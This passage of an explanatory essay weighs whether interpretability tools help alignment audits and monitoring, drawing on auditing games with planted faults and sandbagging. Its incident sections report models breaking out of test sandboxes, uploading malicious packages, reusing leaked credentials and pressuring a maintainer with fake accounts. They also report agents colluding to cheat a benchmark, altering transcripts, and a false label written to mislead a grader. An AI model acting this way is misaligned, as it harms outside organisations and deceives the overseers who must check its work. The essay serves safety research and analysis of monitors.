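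The SAE did better when the auditor started from the odd behaviour itself. Searching the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe turns up more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features for reward-model biases were active among the features for cooking. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This test is closer to the position of an engineer who has seen a model misbehave and doesn't know why. However, the researchers who ran this comparison already knew which features would be suspicious.

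Four teams with different skills and access are too few to show how much any one tool helped. Anthropic concluded that its work so far had not established whether interpretability helps alignment audits in practice.

### Replacing the teams with agents

A person can take part in a given audit only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but a language model can start afresh any number of times. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an agent that investigated the same model organism by chatting with it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. For comparison, four independent single attempts would include at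 least one success 43 per cent of the time.

Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the SAE helped only when its training text included the fabricated documents. Agents with an SAE trained on other text failed. An SAE that must be trained on the incriminating documents may be little more than a complicated way to search for them. It is also likely to miss faults that a model learns from hints scattered across many documents when no single passage describes the fault.

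The same project included a simpler agent that held hundreds of parallel conversations with a model. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but also produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to read. The planted behaviours were different from the reward-model fault, so the two success rates aren't comparable.

### Auditing without the training data

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with NLAs. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that excluded the fabricated documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original contest. To win, its report had to establish that the audited model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited known biases in reward models.

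Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found text that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

These figures allow a rough calculation of narrowing, if each failed audit counts as one wrong hypothesis. When every audit independently succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of failures before the first success is

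$$E[W] = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

On average, 7.3 audits fail before the first success at a 12 per cent success rate, and 32.3 fail at 3 per cent, so the NLA avoids at least 25 failed audits. This assumes that somebody can recognise the correct report, which is harder in a real audit because nobody knows the answer. It also leaves out the resources needed to train the NLA.

The benefit depended on which training data the agent could access. NLAs improved the win rate of agents with access to all the training data, but didn't help agents with access only to the pretraining data, which contained the fabricated documents. Those agents did well with search alone. They often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the NLA almost a distraction in that case. Agents with only the pretraining data also did better than agents with all the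 data, who assumed the fault came from later stages of training and mostly searched in the wrong place.

SAEs did not reliably help in any of these conditions. They revealed features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. NLAs helped agents make that connection, and they narrowed the search for a cause once an agent had seen an odd behaviour, but they did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

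The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work on this model organism had located a feature for reward-model bias. This made the test easier than a real audit, because auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never mentioned reward models. Auditors might therefore have to train several NLAs, or they could pick the wrong layer and find only the symptoms of a fault.

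The result matters most to people who have a model's weights but not its training data, such as outside auditors of an open model. Developers normally have both, but Anthropic notes that the documents responsible for a real fault may be extremely rare, or there may be no specific documents to find.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on one model with a planted fault can't show whether it works on other faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one per model. Some models flattered every user, some favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and some criticised AI regulation when someone raised a specific law.

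Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. One method only showed a model examples of answers that concealed the behaviour, while the other also penalised answers that revealed it. This produced 56 models. They report that the models trained on documents confessed in about 51 per cent of tests before the training against confession, and in about 2 per cent after the version with penalties.

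The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

The best tools worked only with a model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the auditing agent gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's answer. These tools helped a great deal in "scaffolded" versions, in which another model wrote a varied batch of inputs and ran them all, but none helped when the agent had to write every input itself. The last column of the table shows the ratio of failed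 audits to successful ones.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Failed audits per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 1.8 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | 0.7 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | 0.9 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | 0.9 |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% | 2.2 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% | 3.5 |

Honesty steering is the only white-box tool in the table, meaning one that uses the model's internals, and it made audits less successful. The other four white-box tools were a second kind of steering, an SAE, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which turns an activation into the words it would favour as the next token. The effect of the five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average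 success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations and given the same mild training, they changed it by less than a percentage point. On models given the stricter training, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 points.

The stricter training also made most of the black-box tools ineffective when the model had learned its behaviour from conversations. On these models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points. Most of the large gains in the table therefore came from models trained on documents. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on more than 80 per cent of those models, perhaps because it has the model produce the same kind of text it was trained on.

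The model that criticised AI regulation shows why the choice of baseline matters. In the version trained on documents with the milder concealment training, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone. With an SAE it found the behaviour in 8, because features for AI governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy. But it found the behaviour in 15 audits with scaffolded prefilling, and in 14 with activation oracles. The researchers had used this model and 11 others while developing their tools, which may have inflated the scores of all three tools.

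None of the white-box tools helped with another model, which gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent used scaffolded user sampling to have the model write messages from users, and some were from people who said they worked at Anthropic. That prompted the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different AI companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

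The comparison may be slightly unfair to the tools that read activations. They ran on 50 fixed, generic prompts, whereas the agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to try next. A behaviour that appears only in conversations with Anthropic staff might leave little trace in activations from generic prompts. *AuditBench* therefore tests particular ways of using a model's internals, and a tool that read activations might do better if the agent could choose the prompts.

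### Good evidence that agents did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the fault. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents sometimes ignored a tool, and in two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Agents also followed false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often produced confessions to faults it did not have, and the agent then investigated those. An agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent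 went on to ask generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

Black-box tools had the same problem. Petri's summaries of its conversations with one model described enthusiasm that grew over the conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents took it for sycophancy. The gap is therefore partly a weakness of the agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that better agents may narrow it. Even so, an incident team has to use the investigators it has, and the model is no less opaque to them if the correct feature is on a long list and nobody recognises its importance.

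### When the auditor already knows there is a fault

In all these audits, investigators knew that the model had something to find. The scoring also allowed wrong answers. In *AuditBench*, an agent that proposed nine wrong hypotheses and one correct one counted as successful. An investigator testing those ten in random order would go through an average of 4.5 wrong hypotheses before reaching the correct one.

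Most of the models a developer audits may have no hidden objective, which would make false alarms a serious problem. In a hypothetical example, suppose that 20 models in every 1,000 have one, and that an audit catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 18 faulty models and 98 sound ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

Two contests included models without planted faults. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of three or four investigators tried to find models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could. To win outright, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for every model that was sandbagging and at 50 per cent or less for every model that wasn't, and give clear evidence for each model it identified as sandbagging. Sheshadri and colleagues report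 that access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify the models with planted faults. White-box tools might have succeeded, but this result doesn't show that they would have.

In the other contest, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the methods that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The researchers had not trained the three models to conceal their sabotage, so this test was easier than the others. Two benign models are also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

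### Are planted faults easier to read?

To plant a fault, researchers usually train a finished model on a large amount of text about one subject. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such narrow training could leave unusually clear traces. In a model trained to keep a word secret, for example, an auditor can check which concepts are active just as the model begins its answer and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. They report that similar strategies work on the model organism with the reward-model biases.

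Natural faults rarely stand out like this. In Gemma's case, the "max" and "min" parameters that caused the mistake were in the prompt, so an auditor would expect those concepts to be active even if they had not caused it. This may be why activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs, which all helped in audits of planted faults, did not help agents predict natural behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues also left a stronger agent, Claude Fable 5, running overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, but still found no benefit.

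Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a fault matters. They gave models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They planted each quirk with seven training methods, adjusting the training so that the resulting 61 models showed their quirks about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

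For most quirks and tools, some versions of the model were much easier to read than others, but no training method consistently produced the easiest. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into data from a late stage of the model's original training, often produced models that were harder to read than those from the usual methods. Quirks were generally much harder to detect in fresh models that the researchers trained to imitate the quirky ones. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

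In most of the models included in the same study's main results, an investigator who read ordinary responses on unrelated subjects could hardly ever guess the quirk. A white-box tool that revealed the quirk in these models therefore added information that casual testing would have missed. However, most of the tests compared each model with the version from before the quirk was planted, which a developer usually has but an outside auditor may not.

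*How to train your model organism* (2026) likewise found that a planted fault's realism, on several measures, correlates with how auditable it is. The study used models trained on medical questions and did not establish that realism causes the difference. Neither study shows how readable natural faults are. But a tool's success rate on one set of planted faults is clearly a poor guide to its success rate on another, let alone on natural faults.

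### Who sets the test and marks it

The people who build an interpretability tool have often also built the audit that tests it. Anthropic's researchers developed their 2025 auditing agents on the same reward-model audit they used to evaluate them, and acknowledged that this could make the results unrepresentative. For the NLA audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with the grading rules from that earlier work, but found that they gave too little credit to reports based on a model's internals and added a clause to correct this. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the grades from Claude Opus 4.6, the grader, matched their own.

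The change was reasonable, since the old rules favoured agents that found the fabricated documents, which agents without training data could not do. It was also likely to raise scores especially for agents with NLAs. The researchers fixed the rules before grading all the audits, which limits how far they could have tuned them to get a good result. But nobody outside the project checked whether other fair rules would have produced the same gap.

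There is little sign that these researchers hid bad news. Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote the NLA study, *AuditBench*, in which black-box tools did better, and the study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which none of the three tools helped. But the same small group has chosen many of the faults, tools and scoring rules, which is a weakness of this research. The sandbagging contest divided these jobs. One team trained the models and tried to defeat the investigators, who had developed most of their methods before the contest began, and a referee judged the evidence.

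## Investigating and monitoring production models

Faults in production models are not planted deliberately, so investigators have no known cause to check a diagnosis against. They have to confirm it in other ways, such as changing the prompt, searching the training data or trying a second tool. Anthropic has published several diagnoses of its Claude models, which it can investigate because it has both the weights and the training data. It also had methods that took less work, and these would probably have been enough in some of the cases.

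### Claude Sonnet 4.5 with less suspicion of a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic placed the model in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into a misaligned action. It never took one, but in more than 80 per cent of the scenarios it said it suspected a test, so the perfect score might not carry over to real use. Anthropic ran a follow-up experiment and described it in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and risks. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by a developer of activation probes, summarises the results.

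The researchers looked for directions in the activations that seemed to represent the suspicion. Some were simply the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and those for the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". When they steered the model away from these directions, its responses expressed suspicion less often. With some directions, it also took the misaligned action in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases, though most settings gave rates between 0 and 5 per cent. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

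The 8 per cent figure may not be the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because steering may have side effects. The random directions show that not just any disturbance brings the behaviour back, but they can't show that the chosen directions represent only suspicion of a test. A direction that separates fiction from reality might also represent a general sense that something about a situation is odd, and an assistant ought to be more careful in an odd situation whether or not anyone is testing it. Henry reports Anthropic's view that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. If so, steering removed that reminder, and the steered model may behave worse than the ordinary one would in real use.

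The figures are also imprecise. A model that misbehaved 3 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 100 independent scenarios without misbehaving. The 8 or 9 per cent comes from the most harmful of several settings, and the highest of several noisy results tends to be an overestimate. Even that rate was no worse than the roughly 11 per cent for Sonnet 4.5's predecessor.

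The transcripts showed that Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test, but not whether the suspicion affected its behaviour. Steering added evidence that it did, or at least that the score of 0 per cent depended on something in those directions. Testers can also investigate this by making the scenarios more realistic, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later did for Opus 4.6. That does not require access to the weights, but testers have to guess which details made the model suspect a test.

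### English questions, Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence that a mention of vodka in one prompt did not explain the Russian reply. When they ran an NLA on the activations, its text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when they changed the drink to champagne. The NLA's text suggested that Opus kept treating the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt.

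They then took five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language, and counted how often the NLA's text mentioned each language. The text persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply, well before the model wrote anything in it. It hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so the result did not simply reflect a general tendency to mention them.

This suggested that the training data included prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's first language from faint clues and reply in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

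This diagnosis is very useful to an engineer because she can correct or delete the bad pairs. Retraining the model without them would test the cause more strictly than finding them did. A short program that compared the language of each prompt with the language of its reply would also have found these pairs, and someone whose model answered in the wrong language might well have tried that early on. The NLA helped by making this cause a higher priority to check. To measure how many hours it saved, Anthropic would have needed a second team working on the same fault without it.

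### A rigged tool and a false label

While testing Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its answer was correct, but the behavior is dangerous because in other cases the model could discard a correct result in favor of its own wrong answer.

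The NLA's text suggested that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that stored answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, and when the model wrote its answer, the stored result had more influence than the tool's. Both methods use the same model's activations, but in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence for this explanation.

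The NLA's text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. This part of the diagnosis is weaker because it relies on the text not mentioning deception at earlier tokens, and the same NLA had missed Opus's suspicion of a test right beside the passage where Opus stated it.

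A behavioural test could have shown much of this. Researchers could easily give Opus a problem too long to solve without the tool. If it then reported the tool's number, that would support the stored-answer account. This test would reveal little about intent, which is the question that most needed internal evidence.

Intent was also in question with Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. During training, it received a task with an instruction not to use macros, which are shortcuts that run a stored series of steps. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA's text described reasoning about a grader and described the line as a way to mislead that grader. None of this reasoning appeared in what the model wrote.

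A reviewer who read the script could have caught the false line without an NLA. The NLA added a possible motive, which matters to a developer deciding what to fix. If the model had picked up a bad habit of labelling scripts, a few corrected examples might be enough. If it wrote the line to get a higher score, the developer has to look for other tasks where the grading rewards cheating. The motive for the macro is still a hypothesis. The best evidence that NLAs can detect this kind of reasoning comes from a different model, Opus 4.6, in the toy task with odd and even numbers.

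### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret on a simulated network. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and examined the first three in depth.

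The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. The model registered an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that account, but by September it thought it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

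Most of the evidence that changed its mind came from experiments on behaviour:

- Researchers showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real at only about 1 per cent of its steps.
- They went back to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then said that the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. It took actions outside the exercise about as often as before, roughly 45 per cent of the time.
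- They added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. The model never uploaded the package by the original route after that, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

Anthropic concluded from these results that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The experiments could not show whether the model had, in some sense, internally represented that this interpretation was wrong, so the researchers examined its activations.

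The researchers used two tools, an NLA and the template lens (T-lens). The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation found just before a given word in a large collection of text. While Mythos 5 was describing its environment as simulated, the T-lens picked up words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched passages. Mythos 5 referred to the simulation at 234 steps, and at 44 of these (19 per cent) the NLA's text indicated that something was real. The researchers had excluded places where the surrounding text raised the question, since the NLA might have been repeating that text.

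Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not match its internal state. That caution is justified because the NLA's text can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, when Mythos 5 reached a payment page and called it simulated, the NLA's text described a real Stripe checkout page as having loaded. This could reflect a belief that the page was real, or only describe a page that looked exactly like Stripe's. A useful control would be to run the NLA on exercises that really were simulated and see how often it produced the same text. If it did so at 19 per cent of steps there too, the figure would not be evidence of a mismatch.

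Anthropic ran a control on an unreleased research model, which had also attacked a real company's systems while calling them simulated. Researchers asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it would stop, but in 210 of those it then continued the task. The NLA's text showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. The researchers found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, but only about 15 answers to this question seem to fit that description. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would show no sign of it about half the time, so unless the control also included answers to other questions, it was too small to be very informative.

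Researchers hardly needed internal evidence to explain the third incident. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise, and in its reasoning it openly described the company's website as real. When researchers reran the episode unchanged, the model interacted with the real site about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made no difference, but a banner forbidding access cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. These changes to the text showed that the model had assumed it had permission.

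Anthropic said it trusted the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. It was less certain about the reruns and the internal evidence. Without the NLA and T-lens results, the assessment would keep its main findings, biased reasoning and recklessness, but lose a hint that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not voice.

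The researchers also used no interpretability tools when they looked for a cause in training. They had language models scan training transcripts for similar reasoning, and they compared versions of Mythos 5 trained in different ways. In tests designed to provoke such reasoning, the final model averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. A version trained on more exercises that rewarded good conduct, such as stopping at a legitimate obstacle, averaged about 2.8. Anthropic thinks that leaving some of these exercises out was a mistake, but it did not find a definite root cause. Investigators using an NLA had traced the Russian replies to particular examples, but biased reasoning probably has no source that specific.

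Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how serious the problem was, because they had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Better tools for reading activations would not have helped, because auditors can read a model's activations only on inputs that someone has given it.

### The UK test, examined from outside

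Mythos 5 was also involved in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. This time the testers had deliberately left internet access on. UK AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026 with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

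Anthropic's interpretability team also worked on that assessment. AISI's researchers investigated independently, and their study is a useful comparison because it relied on behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation, ran models through it and asked them questions about what was in scope. Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but weaker results.

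AISI therefore reached much the same diagnosis as Anthropic had in September, using methods that need no access to a model's internals. In Anthropic's reruns, a plain statement that the host was real stopped the original attack, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. This difference matters in practice. The wording and position of the statement may explain it, since Anthropic also found that a reminder about scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came last in the text but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. More behavioural experiments could settle the question.

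### The Hugging Face breach

The largest of the summer's incidents happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It then invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), summarising their findings, writes that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the benchmark and that 700 of them joined the attack.

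The investigators worked from text. METR (2026) says OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts in mid-August, after METR had pointed out gaps. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports a total of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI staff also answered questions. Henry searched METR's 91 pages for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them, as he had when he read OpenAI's own report.

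This was partly a necessity. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. METR could not query it, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody could therefore run the transcripts through the model again to recover the activations.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only in small ways, and it could not rule out changes it had missed. Henry takes this as an argument for reading internals, which do not depend on what an agent writes. This holds only for activations recorded as the model runs. If an investigator recovers them later from an altered transcript, the model will compute activations for the altered text. A developer who wants this evidence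 therefore has to record activations at the time, or keep the model and an unaltered log.

Text was enough to establish who did what, when, and how the agents organised themselves. It might also have been enough to prevent the breach. OpenAI wrote that the monitor it now uses on written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face but, as Henry points out, that monitor was not running at the time.

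### What a monitor has to do

An investigator may spend weeks on one transcript, but a monitor has to check a huge number of them while the models are running. Cost and false alarms therefore matter far more. A probe is cheap because it does very little arithmetic. For each token it computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the activation, and $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from labelled examples. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. With 8,000 numbers in each activation, that takes about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 70 billion to process the same token. An NLA's long explanations make reading a token cost hundreds of times as much as processing it did. A developer can afford to run a probe on everything, and could save the NLA for tokens that the probe or some other monitor has flagged.

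Anthropic checked which of its existing monitors would have caught its three main incidents. It collected probe scores on the models' actions from its cyber classifiers, the safeguards that stop users of its released models from carrying out attacks. Auto mode, a feature of its coding product, checks each action before the model carries it out. The offline monitor is a language model that reads transcripts afterwards.

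| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers (probe scores on actions) | over 40% of turns flagged | over 40% of turns flagged | over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | about 1% of actions flagged | incident flagged | about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |

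The probes appear to perform best, since a single flag is enough to end a session, but these results don't show that a probe can tell an authorised exercise from an attack on a real company. The probes detect hacking, which the exercises asked for, and they flagged many turns before the models had reached the public internet. Anthropic does not use the cyber classifiers or auto mode in its cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much. It has since built monitors that block attempts to leave the test environment, and reports that these catch the incidents reliably.

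The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of them. In the research model's case, by contrast, the monitor flagged the behavior only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm, and it did not flag the actions alone. Written reasoning can therefore help or mislead a monitor, and a developer can't know in advance which it will do.

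The table does not give false-alarm rates, which a developer also needs. Even a low rate would produce many false alarms at the scale of Anthropic's search for further incidents. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer look, and found no new incident as serious as the four it already knew of, which had involved seven runs in all. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless transcripts would raise about 481,000 false alarms over the same collection. At one minute each, a person would need about 8,000 hours, or four working years, to check them. If the monitor blocks actions, each false alarm also interrupts somebody's work.

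Raising a probe's threshold cuts false alarms but makes the probe miss more real faults. To choose a threshold, a developer needs labelled examples of the behaviour, and examples of a model knowingly attacking a real company are rare. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says of monitoring techniques in general that many are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

### When written reasoning is a weaker guide

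Reading what a model writes is still the simplest way to monitor it, and the value of other methods depends on how well this works. Reading may be becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can do more of its thinking without writing it down, a monitor that reads only text will miss more. Lindsey gives this as one reason his team is moving towards work that should benefit safety sooner.

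According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That fits the evidence from the incidents, where Anthropic's researchers would not treat NLA readings as decisive even after weeks of study, while a monitor has to act on such readings in seconds.

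A weak monitor can still be worth running if it fails in different cases from the others. Henry quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as saying that interpretability adds value if it has "some signal and is de-correlated". Suppose that a monitor of written reasoning misses 30 per cent of bad runs and a probe misses 40 per cent (both numbers invented). If their failures are independent, only 12 per cent of bad runs get past both. If the probe catches only runs that the other monitor also catches, it adds nothing and 30 per cent still get through. The Mythos 5 transcript would be a good test of which case is closer to the truth, because the text monitor failed on it. However, the probes flagged it only as hacking, and there are still no NLA readings from true simulations to serve as a control.

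Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, doubts that either kind of monitor can ever be completely sound. He argues that a model computes with activations, and that translating these into human language always risks losing something. This risk applies to probes for named concepts as much as to written reasoning. He wants developers to add protections that do not depend on understanding the model. One is taint tracking, in which the system labels all data that came from the model and keeps it away from anything the developer has decided the model must never influence.

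A monitor can be unsound and still catch most attacks, so monitors remain useful despite this argument. But a developer should not rely on one to contain a capable model. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

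## How research groups have judged the practical return

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-run aim to a medical scan. Developers would scan a new model for tendencies to lie or seek power, gaps in its safeguards and other weaknesses, treat any problems with further training, and scan again.

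Amodei was in a hurry because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems worked. He also had grounds for optimism, because Anthropic had found 30 million features in a mid-sized commercial model and several teams had found the planted fault in the company's first blind audit. But he estimated that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, of which 30 million is only 3 per cent. He bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

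Anthropic had not reached the 2027 goal by early December 2026. Its interpretability team does not yet trust its production monitors as a primary line of defence, and auditing agents with an NLA but no training data found a planted fault in at most 15 per cent of attempts. "By 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, so there may be some time left. It will be hard to show that anyone has met the goal, because a developer can't know that a tool detects most problems without knowing how many it misses, and nobody knows that for a production model.

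### Finding a fault and ruling one out

A month after Amodei's essay, Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, criticised an argument he had once accepted, that interpretability offers a route to highly reliable safeguards because a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have serious flaws, but thinks people overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability, which exist even if a model is not trying to hide anything. Researchers can find evidence of deception inside a model, but proving that there is no deception would be extremely hard, because they may have missed it.

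A simple calculation shows the difference. Let $p$ be the share of models that have a hidden objective, $s$ the share of those objectives that a search finds, and $f$ the share of sound models in which it wrongly reports one. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model has a hidden objective after each result:

$$P(\text{objective} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

$$P(\text{objective} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

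Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that a search flags 40 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest (all these numbers are invented). It flags 49 models, 40 of them correctly, so a flagged model has an 82 per cent chance of having a hidden objective, up from 10 per cent before the search. Of the 951 models it does not flag, 60 have a hidden objective, so the chance for an unflagged model falls only to 6.3 per cent.

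| Objectives found | False alarms | Chance of an objective after a report | Chance after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1% | 63% | 8.7% |
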